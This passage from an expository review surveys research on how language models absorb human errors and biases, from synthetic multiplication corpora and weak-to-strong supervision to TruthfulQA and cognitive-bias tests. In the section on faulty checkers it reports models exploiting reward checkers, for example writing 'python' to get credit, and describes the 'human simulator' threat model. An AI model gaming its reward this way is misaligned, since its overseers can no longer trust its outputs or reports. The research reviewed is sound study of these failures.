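When one rule produces all the wrong solutions, the models tend to prefer whichever solution is more common in their training text. Krestnikov varied the proportion of right and wrong solutions for the 3.5-million-parameter models and went back to comparing pairs, which is fair when there is only one wrong solution to compare. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the models preferred the wrong one in 53% of pairs. This rose to 72% when wrong solutions made up 60% of the text, and to 90% when they made up 80%. The models clearly follow the majority, but imperfectly, since an ideal predictor would prefer the more common solution in every pair.

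Models can still favor right solutions when random errors outnumber them by much more. In another experiment, models with 86 million parameters saw each problem once with a right solution and four times with different random errors. Matching these frequencies would give the right solution 20%, but the models gave it 36.1%. The right solution still beat an individual wrong one in 76.3% of pairs. On the same test, the excess over the baseline rose from 6 points with one error per problem to 16 with four, though only from 7 to 11 among solutions of equal length. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference does not shrink as random errors multiply.

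For human text, this suggests that how often people are wrong matters less than how often they are wrong in the same way.

### When the model can learn which error to expect

Human errors often fall between a single rule and pure chance. For example, people who confuse neighbouring entries in a times table make different errors on different problems, but the problem helps to predict the error.

Krestnikov built an artificial version of this situation. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus an amount from a fixed table of ten. In the simplest condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which amount to add. If the entry for 8 were 30, every wrong answer would be 30 too high when that number ended in 8. Harder conditions used the sum of two or three last digits. Another condition used a formula involving all the numbers in the problem to choose from the full list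 of possible wrong answers instead of the table. No model learned that formula.

The researcher scored all these models against the same list of wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem. For models with 474 million parameters, the right answer's share was 54.9% when the errors were random and 54.8% when they followed a formula the model could not learn. The share was about 49% with two or three digits and 43.4% with one. The one-digit result stayed between 43% and 45% at all five sizes tested, up to 3.08 billion parameters.

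These results show that a model favors the right answer over errors that follow a formula, just as it does over random errors, if it cannot learn the formula, but the right answer loses this advantage when the model can learn it.

The fall below 50% is harder to explain, since an ideal predictor would stay at 50% in every condition. One reading is that the model was less confident about the right product, because the shortfall came from the probability on wrong answers on the list other than the one the text used. Another is that a learnable pattern draws the model towards the false answers. But the model had not simply switched to the wrong answer in the text, since the right answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared with that answer alone.

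The experiment does not distinguish between them. The random and one-digit corpora contained different problems, so their models may not have been equally good at multiplication, and Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities before deleting the trained models. Rerunning the experiment with identical problems and recording the probabilities themselves might settle the question. So far, the evidence supports the claim that predictable errors avoid the penalty random errors receive, but not the claim that models prefer predictable errors to correct answers.

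### Withdrawn claims and a consistent rule that lost

The paper's title comes from its original explanation that training favours whatever compresses the text best. A correct rule describes half the corpus briefly, while random errors need a separate description for each problem. If so, truth's advantage should grow as the falsehoods take longer to describe.

Krestnikov tested this by increasing the number of false rules from one to ten and assigning one to each problem at random. The model preferred the right solution in 46.6% of pairs with one rule and 88.3% with ten, as the theory predicted. But the right solution's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%, because the rise in pairs had come from splitting the wrong side's probability among more solutions. In a second test, a single false rule drew on 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the right solution's share did not rise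 with the number of constants, and it was 51.3% with 64.

The current version withdraws three earlier claims: that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false description, that consistent errors push the right solution below chance, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression remains only as one possible interpretation of the results.

The test with stored constants also produced an exception to the main finding. Its simplest rule, with one constant, was perfectly consistent, yet models favoured the right solution over it 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule was constructed differently from those in the main experiment, and Krestnikov leaves open which property made it lose. Models can therefore favour the truth over a consistent error, though they did not do so with the other consistent rules in these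 experiments.

### Students of a faulty teacher

A few years earlier, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had studied the structure of errors using models that already knew a good deal. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they investigated whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor, had it label examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, which means they trained an existing model further on narrower material.

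They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the larger model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student model has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, which gives a score of 0.5. A student model that copies its teacher exactly, errors included, recovers none of the gap. On language tasks, the largest student models often recovered more than half of it.

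In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested how this depends on the kind of error by varying the structure of the labels while keeping their accuracy equal. The cleanest test used science questions and very simple classifiers. A language model turned each question into a long list of numbers, the model's internal activations. The teacher classifiers received only the first part of each list, and the student classifiers received more. A student could therefore reproduce its teacher exactly by not using the extra numbers.

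The students in this test were barely more accurate than their teachers. They agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right, which means they had copied some of the errors. When the researchers replaced the teachers' labels with correct labels, some of them flipped at random to match the teachers' accuracy, the students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from.

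A third test combined both kinds of error. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the teacher had before the flips, removing what Kahneman and colleagues call noise and keeping what they call bias.

Burns and colleagues found similar effects when they fine-tuned whole language models. Results varied widely between sets of labels with the same number of errors. In one set, for example, the errors fell on the longest questions, and the students quickly learned this easily detected pattern. When labels were flipped at random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

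The most extreme test added the teacher's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so a student could match every label, right or wrong, by copying one word. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The researchers' extra training term, which rewards a student for favoring its own predictions over the labels, had raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to 0.046 with the verdict in the question.

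Unlike Krestnikov's models, these students had already learned a lot from human text before training on the faulty labels. This prior knowledge helped them disregard errors they could not predict, but gave them almost no protection against errors that were trivial to copy.

### The human simulator

However, larger students reproduced their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity and were likewise trained to match the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones, at least from the limited data used in fine-tuning.

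There is a strong reason to doubt that this holds for human errors, though it would be good news for anyone who hopes that scale alone makes models more truthful. The students had been trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, but had no comparable training in predicting the output of small language models, including their errors. Human errors are part of what a base model is trained to predict, and a larger base model should predict them better. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their setup and the problem they care about, and warn that it may have made their results look too good.

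The underlying worry comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues about eliciting the knowledge inside a model. The report describes a "human simulator", a model trained to give true answers that has instead learned to give the answers a human would give. It behaves identically to a truthful model wherever the human trainers are right. Where the trainers are wrong, it matches their labels better than a truthful model does, so training favours it.

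A base model is meant to be a human simulator in this sense, because it is trained to predict what people write. Simulating people becomes a failure only when developers want true answers but train on human judgments that contain learnable errors. A trained predictor may already have much of what it needs to model those judgments.

The amount of training also matters. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data would fit the teacher's labels perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students often became more accurate at first and then got worse, sometimes before they had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

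In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of simple networks. With abundant data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but overtraining can later undo some of the improvement. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows for a different statistical model that training on biased labels does not generally lead to the right answer, no matter how much data the student gets. More data averages out random errors but makes a shared bias easier to learn.

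### Errors a student can represent

Theoretical work since then gives a more exact account of why two teachers with equally large errors can have different effects. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider students that learn numerical estimates by a linear method. For the simplest type, the student's average squared error is

A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the squared error the student would have after training on correct answers, e is the teacher's error, and P keeps only the part of that error that the student can represent. The double bars stand for the size of that part, so the second term is its average square. The student filters out the rest.

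A student model that can only fit straight lines won't learn its teacher's errors if the teacher's estimates wobble around the correct line in a curve that no straight line can follow. If the estimates instead lie on a line that is slightly too steep, the student learns that same line. Li and Cai give an example with two groups of teachers, both with an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one group, which is better than its teachers, and 6 with the other, which is worse.

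This result is less reassuring for large language models, which can represent far more than straight lines. A model that can represent nearly any regular pattern can represent most systematic errors. It can still fail to learn an error if examples are scarce or the text lacks the information needed to predict it.

A student may also need knowledge that its teacher lacks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much different models' mistakes overlap beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from a weaker teacher's labels on tasks where the two differed more. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that students correct errors by drawing on other knowledge. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which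 would leave them less to teach one another.

### Random noise in training and in rewards

Earlier research on image classifiers found that neural networks tolerate many random labels. Krestnikov cites a 2017 paper by Rolnick and colleagues in which networks learned the right pattern even when wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. Language models show a similar tolerance, but some of the evidence concerns noise quite unlike human error.

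In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens, to imitate the gibberish that faulty web pages leave in training data. When gibberish made up 20% of the training data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Their analysis assumes that clean text and gibberish never begin the same way, so a model can recognise gibberish and treat it separately, with little effect on its other predictions.

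A wrong sum differs from gibberish because it follows the same problem as the right answer, so the model must divide its probability between the two. A model's robustness to gibberish is therefore weak evidence that it is robust to mistakes.

Closer evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a checker rewards a model for solving problems correctly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimals with checkers designed to make mistakes. With moderate numbers of random mistakes, the models mostly learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as they did without them. When the checker consistently accepted certain wrong answers, the models learned to exploit it.

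One checker accepted any wrong answer close enough to the correct one. Within about 50 training steps, nearly all of the model's wrong answers were close enough to earn a reward, and improvement stalled. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that this model ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

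Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They also describe limits to how well models tolerate random errors. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after the checker had reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without reversals. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

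These results can't carry over directly to next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model can find the checker's mistakes and produce more of whatever earns a reward. A predictor learns from text others have already written, so it cannot make an error more common in its own training data. In both settings, a model can learn an error only if something it has access to predicts when the error occurs.

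### From synthetic errors to web text

Krestnikov's experiments show that next-token prediction does not by itself remove a consistent falsehood. One clear case is enough to establish this conclusion, and the models' small size does not weaken it much. But the size of an effect in 5,000 invented problems is a poor guide to its size on the web, for several reasons.

First, the synthetic problems contain no information about who wrote the solution, while web text contains plenty. Spelling, vocabulary, the type of site and the surrounding argument may all indicate whether a writer is likely to hold a particular misconception. A model that uses this information can retain both the error and the right answer and produce whichever fits the context, which a 50% share cannot describe.

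Other text on the web may also contradict the consequences of a false claim. For example, a recipe with the wrong oven temperature can attract complaints about burnt cakes. Krestnikov tried something comparable by adding steps that check a faulty result against another calculation. With these steps, the right solution won 70.9% of pairs instead of 47.2% in models with 3.5 million parameters, and 60.5% instead of 51.4% in models with 86 million. But each comparison included only one wrong solution, and nobody has measured the share for this condition, so the results only give reason to suspect that contradictions help.

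Real errors are also less clearly random or systematic than synthetic ones, because human slips favour some wrong answers over others and people apply faulty procedures inconsistently. The experiment with learnable errors suggests that such partial regularity matters, but its errors followed an arbitrary table that no human would use.

Krestnikov tested natural text once, by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version, each name always had the same replacement, as if Peru replaced France everywhere. The models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so here too they did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood. In the other version, the replacements were random, and the models preferred the true paragraph about 70% of the time. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that only matched frequencies would prefer the true paragraph in nearly every pair.

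Adding up the probabilities of all the possible false versions did not solve the problem. Even paragraphs with just one name to replace had about 2,800 of them. A model with 86 million parameters, trained on unaltered Wikipedia, should have given the true version nearly all the probability, but it gave it 5.6% because the tiny probabilities of so many alternatives added up to far more. Most natural text therefore lacks the exact baseline that makes the mathematical experiments convincing.

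The errors that Burns and colleagues studied are no closer to human ones. Some came from small language models and others from artificial rules, and most tasks had two possible labels. Their results show that student models respond very differently to equally accurate labels depending on the pattern of errors. They do not show where human errors fall between random label flips and errors that match a verdict written into the question.

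*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that base models may reproduce the many factual errors that large training corpora often contain, and that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions. In practice, how often a model reproduces misconceptions depends on which ones people write down, how often others correct them and what the surrounding text reveals. Researchers who build synthetic corpora set all three in advance.

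## Shared misconceptions and biases in models trained on human text

Models trained on Krestnikov's synthetic corpora usually learned a consistent error just as well as they learned the truth. Web text also contains consistent errors, but nobody can count how many writers repeat each one. Researchers therefore give trained models questions that many people get wrong and compare the models' answers with people's.

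### Popular misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The paper calls such an answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training text, so that the training loss rewards it. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct product is 152,643). This error is a failure to learn multiplication rather than an imitative falsehood, since few people would write that answer.

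A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should get more products right but also repeat more misconceptions. The largest model in each family was generally the least truthful, which fits this prediction. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model score was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94%.

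Part of the trend may come from the scoring. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so even "No comment" counts. The smaller models' answers were less informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. But larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

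Lin and colleagues also tested whether the form of the questions caused the errors. They changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. They had also discarded questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, so the remaining questions might have reflected weaknesses peculiar to GPT-3. But GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were not used to select the questions, also got worse with size. These results are good evidence that the models had learned misconceptions from text.

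The scores are much weaker evidence of how accurately the models predict people. Because of the selection, 58% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-3 avoids misconceptions in general. The human score comes from one person who could look things up, so it doesn't measure what the public believes. The models answered at temperature zero, which shows only the most likely answer. Suppose 55% of writers repeat a myth and the rest state the truth. A model that assigns the myth a 55% probability and one that assigns it 95% will both state the myth, but the overconfident model has twice the loss.

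These results are now dated. Lin and colleagues later added scores for newer systems, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, which did better but still fell well short of the human baseline. They expected fine-tuning to help more than increasing model size. An assistant that rejects the knuckle-cracking myth today may do so because of post-training, or it may have been trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021.

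### Intuitive errors in reasoning

Every question in the Cognitive Reflection Test has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new puzzles on the same patterns and compared people's answers with those of ten OpenAI models.

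| | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5% of the time, because most of their answers made little sense (GPT-1 answered one puzzle with "a lot"). Models made the human error only once they could follow the question, and ChatGPT-4 avoided it entirely.

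Hagendorff and Fabi's *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested models from other developers. On the puzzles and a set of trick questions, BLOOM gave the tempting answer 56% of the time and LLaMA 63%. Both are base models, so post-training can't have produced their errors.

Weak arithmetic and missing knowledge don't explain the errors either. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball puzzles, davinci-003 solved all of them. In the published study, davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in trick questions such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" 72% of the time. Hagendorff and colleagues counted such an answer only if the model gave the relevant fact correctly when they asked for it separately.

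It is harder to tell whether the models learned these errors from people. In one new puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but davinci-003 answered $160, as a hurried person might. Because the puzzle was new, the model is unlikely to have copied this answer from its training text. It may have learned the faulty procedure, subtracting one number from the other, from people who used it. Or it may have seen many correct subtractions and learned to subtract whenever a question has roughly this form, in which case the error would look human without having been learned from human errors. Hagendorff and Fabi thought that reproducing human language could only partly explain the results, and suggested that models exploit shortcuts in the wording, as people do.

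The researchers also could not say which change removed the error, because OpenAI had published too little about ChatGPT's training. ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning, but it still solved 88% of the puzzles when the researchers asked for only the shortest possible answer. Examples helped the older model, davinci-003. In one kind of puzzle, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. After davinci-003 was given two solved examples, its accuracy on these puzzles rose from 2% to 92%. These results don't show that ChatGPT-4 had become worse at predicting people's mistakes, since the researchers asked it to solve the puzzles and never asked what most people would answer.

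Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier studies and counted thirteen human-like biases and heuristics that models had shown and seven that they had not. Models share the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, asked ChatGPT to think of a random number and then estimate how many books a bartender owned. When the random number was between 10 and 20, its estimates averaged 21 books, and when the number was between 100 and 200, they averaged 106. People's estimates averaged 23 and 81.

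But a model that makes many errors isn't necessarily making human ones. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human wrong answer 22% of the time and some other wrong answer 44% of the time. For most of the other models too, most wrong answers were unlike people's.

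In more recent work, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answer more like people when a task concerns preferences, but often answer rationally when it concerns beliefs. Post-training might explain this, because a false belief is easier to mark wrong than a dislike of losing money. The division isn't clean, though. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than people on a logic task that usually reveals confirmation bias, except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about how common certain words are, which also concern beliefs, the models showed signs of the human habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind.

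### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Tests of finished assistants can't show at which stage of training a bias arose. To investigate this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped fine-tuning data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its usual set of instructions and answers and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1.

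Models with the same base model had more similar bias scores than models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned by people outside the study also grouped by base model.

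A score of 0.104 means the groups overlap a lot. Before fine-tuning, the base models also showed little or none of the three biases for which the paper compares them. One of these is a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Fine-tuning raised T5's score on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 but lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning therefore made the biases appear, and the base model influenced their direction.

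Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the models acquired a latent bias during pretraining and that fine-tuning made it visible. The base models may instead have answered questions in this format almost at random, which would give scores near zero whatever they had learned.

Even if the base model affects bias more than the fine-tuning data does, the bias may not come from human biases in the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train the same model on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

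### Copying a choice without its cause

A person who takes 28 coins of one kind over 26 of another, when every coin has the same value, wants more money. This choice isn't evidence that they prefer one kind of coin, but two assistants treated similar choices as evidence of such a preference.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. The models then chose between a fixed amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the fixed amount more often when it was in Tenits. When the researchers reversed the currencies in other runs, the models favoured Tanas. In all of its responses, GPT-4o interpreted the reported choices as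 a preference for one of the currencies.

A predictor that had learned why people made these choices would use the amounts, and would predict no preference for Tenits when the amounts are equal. These models seem to have copied the choices without learning the reason for them. The effect was about as strong as in a companion experiment, in which people did give up money to get their favourite currency, preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In that experiment, the models followed people's preference in 37.5% of runs when this cost nothing, and in 17% when it halved the expected payoff.

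The wording of the prompt weakens this evidence. It introduced the choices by stating that people "tend to treat them differently", which suggests a real preference. There was no human comparison group, so we can't tell how many people the wording would have influenced.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested whether models copy a behaviour that a text describes as a bias. They used loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Its strength, λ, is 1 if a person weighs losses and gains equally and 2 if losses count double. The models read the abstract of one of three scientific reviews and then accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79 after reading the abstract of a review that put people's average λ at 1.96, and a λ of 1.04 after reading that of a review that reported almost no loss aversion (1.07). With no abstract, its λ was 1.09. Qwen's λ differed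 in the same direction but much less, with values of 1.17 and 1.05 for the same two abstracts.

But the prompt had told the models to use only the information provided, so copying the people described in the abstract was a reasonable way to follow it. A separate experiment without this instruction gives better evidence. It gave the models invented results in which people were either loss-averse or drawn to gains, and both models' choices shifted to match. Results from 43 people had about as much influence as results from 10,583, although a small sample is a much poorer guide to how people generally behave.

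These experiments can't settle what pretraining does. They put human behaviour into the prompt of an already trained assistant, which may have learned in post-training to go along with what a prompt reports. They also measured the models' own choices, whereas pretraining rewards predictions of what people write. A prompt that lists four choices gives the model little else to copy, while ordinary text often includes people's reasons, arguments and regrets. A predictor that learned the reasons would have a lower loss wherever they affect what people do next. To find out whether training teaches models these reasons, researchers would have to vary the training text, as Krestnikov did with synthetic errors.

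Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for signs of the human cause using an economic theory of why context affects what people buy. According to the theory, people see jam as a treat in a farm shop and care more about its quality, but see it as a staple in a convenience store and care more about its price. The researchers gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, with cues that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often after a treat cue, on average more than twice as often.

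For ten of the models, the researchers could also measure how strongly price and quality affected the choice. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes price matter less and quality matter more. Only 26% of the model and cue combinations showed both changes. If each effect were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the other, 25% would show both by chance.

If the theory is right about people, the models produced the same result as people without the change that causes it in people. This matters because a predictor that has learned only that people buy the expensive jam in a farm shop may predict incorrectly when the price rises.

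### Having a bias and predicting one

A model has a bias if its own answers are skewed in the same way as people's, and it predicts the bias if it gives people's biased answers the right probability. Yudkowsky's actress can predict errors she wouldn't make herself. The distinction almost disappears for a base model, because any answer it gives is a prediction of what some writer would say. But researchers can ask an assistant both what it would choose and what a person would choose.

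*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's predictions with people's choices on 9,831 problems, each a choice between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. When asked to reason step by step and predict a person's choice, GPT-4o nearly always picked the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payoff over many plays. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, compared with 0.48 for people's choices. The reported errors suggest that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble on about 97% of the problems, and that most people chose it on about 74%. When GPT-4o chose for itself, the correlation with the rule was 0.90, so it neither shared people's departures from the rule nor predicted them well.

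Reasoning step by step raised the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. The error probably rose because the model gave a single all-or-nothing answer for each problem. If 60% of people choose a gamble, predicting that everybody will choose it gives a squared error of 0.16, while a blind guess of 50% gives only 0.01. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, and these predictions came closer to what people had chosen.

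Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may partly explain the result, because it removes mistakes from books and articles before models train on them. But they tested assistants, so post-training could also explain it. Other studies of assistants found a similar tendency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length maximise expected gains by default and show only weak loss aversion. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, found that models are highly rational overall, and larger models more so.

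The models did much better at matching people's judgments of other people. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues told the models which set of objects someone had chosen and asked what that person liked. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those people gave. People tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. A model that learned about people from what they write about each other could easily pick up the same assumption.

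However, assistants can predict some biases. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make decisions in a conversation with a chatbot. The six decision problems tested the framing effect, in which wording changes people's choices, and status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. Several models then predicted each person's choice from the conversation and some demographic information.

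Accuracy alone is a poor measure here. If 70% of people keep the status quo, a model that always predicts this is right 70% of the time, but it describes a population in which everyone resists change. Pilli and Nallur therefore also compared the overall pattern of predictions with people's choices. The predictions reproduced both biases and the way a mentally demanding conversation strengthened them. Accuracy for individuals varied by problem. Models from the GPT-4 family predicted people better than the newer GPT-5 did.

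The problems came from well-known studies, which might explain why the models did better here than Liu and colleagues' results would suggest. A model can learn about status quo bias from people who show it or from psychologists who describe it. It can also learn what people wrongly believe from articles that correct myths. This knowledge would help a model predict a bias without making the model biased.

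### How much of human choice is predictable

A correlation of 0.64 with people's choices could be close to the best possible or far from it, depending on how random the choices are. In 2022 the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure called completeness that takes this into account:

completeness = (baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest possible loss)

The baseline is a naive prediction, such as a uniform guess. The lowest possible loss is the irreducible entropy, given the information the predictor has. A model with a completeness of 1 captures everything predictable, and one with a completeness of 0 does no better than the baseline.

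For the pupils who multiplied 0.2 by 0.3, a uniform guess had a loss of 3.58 bits, and the minimum possible loss was 1.63 bits. The 1.95-bit difference is the predictable part, about 54% of the baseline loss. A predictor that gave the shared error its correct probability of 60%, but split the rest evenly among the other answers, had a loss of 2.35 bits. It removed 1.23 of the 1.95 predictable bits, a completeness of 63%. The predictor that put nearly all its probability on the right answer had a loss of 4.70 bits, a completeness of −57%.

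With real people, researchers have to estimate the lowest possible loss. If many people answer the same question, the frequencies of their answers are the best available prediction for another person if nothing else is known about them. This takes many answers, because if people are evenly split and only 15 of them answer, the observed percentage will typically miss the true one by about 13 percentage points.

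Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. They calculated the training loss only on the words that recorded a person's response. On people whose choices were not in the training data, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

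Much of the variation in people's choices that Llama failed to predict was therefore predictable. Pretraining on human text had left Llama's predictions well short of the best available, although Centaur added only 0.15% as many parameters as Llama has. These figures don't give Centaur's completeness, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. In many of the experiments, people make a long series of choices and hardly any two participants have the same history, so researchers can't estimate it by counting how often people choose each option after a given history. Centaur's loss is only an upper limit on how random the choices are, and a better model could lower that limit.

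Centaur also predicted people's choices in experiments unlike those it had trained on. When a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, its loss was 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama. On logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had left out of the training data, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. People also tended to take longer over choices that Centaur predicted with less certainty. These results suggest that it had learned regularities in human choice that extend beyond the 160 experiments, though many of the choices were not errors.

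Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well, but questions on theoretical grounds whether this success indicates an underlying similarity to human cognition. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activations predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, but activations can carry information about what people are doing even if the model works differently. Accurate predictions of choices don't settle the question either. The models that Sun and colleagues tested also chose the expensive jam more often after a treat cue, but mostly without weighing price and quality as the theory says people do.

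## Learning one writer's errors from context

A person's earlier errors often help to predict the next one, just as their earlier choices do. Suppose that one pupil in ten subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so writes 26 for 52 − 38. Without any of the pupil's earlier work, a predictor would give 26 a low probability, but after two earlier errors of the same kind, 26 is by far the most likely answer.

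### Updating on earlier answers

Assume that pupils who use the rule give its answer 95% of the time, and that everyone else gives the same answer 1% of the time by accident. Before it has seen any of the pupil's work, the predictor should give the rule's answer a probability of

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.104

Of this 0.104, rule users contribute 0.095. If the pupil does give the rule's answer, the probability that he or she uses the rule therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.095/0.104, or about 0.91. The next prediction weights the two kinds of pupil accordingly:

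0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.01 ≈ 0.87

| Rule errors seen so far | Probability that the pupil uses the rule | Probability of the rule's answer next | Loss if that answer comes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

One error is strong evidence that a pupil uses the rule because rule users make it 95 times as often as other pupils. If the others made the same error 20% of the time, one error would leave only a 35% chance that the pupil used the rule, so a common error is weak evidence about the pupil who makes it. Correct answers are evidence too. A pupil who makes the error once and then gets a similar sum right has about a 34% chance of next giving the answer the rule produces.

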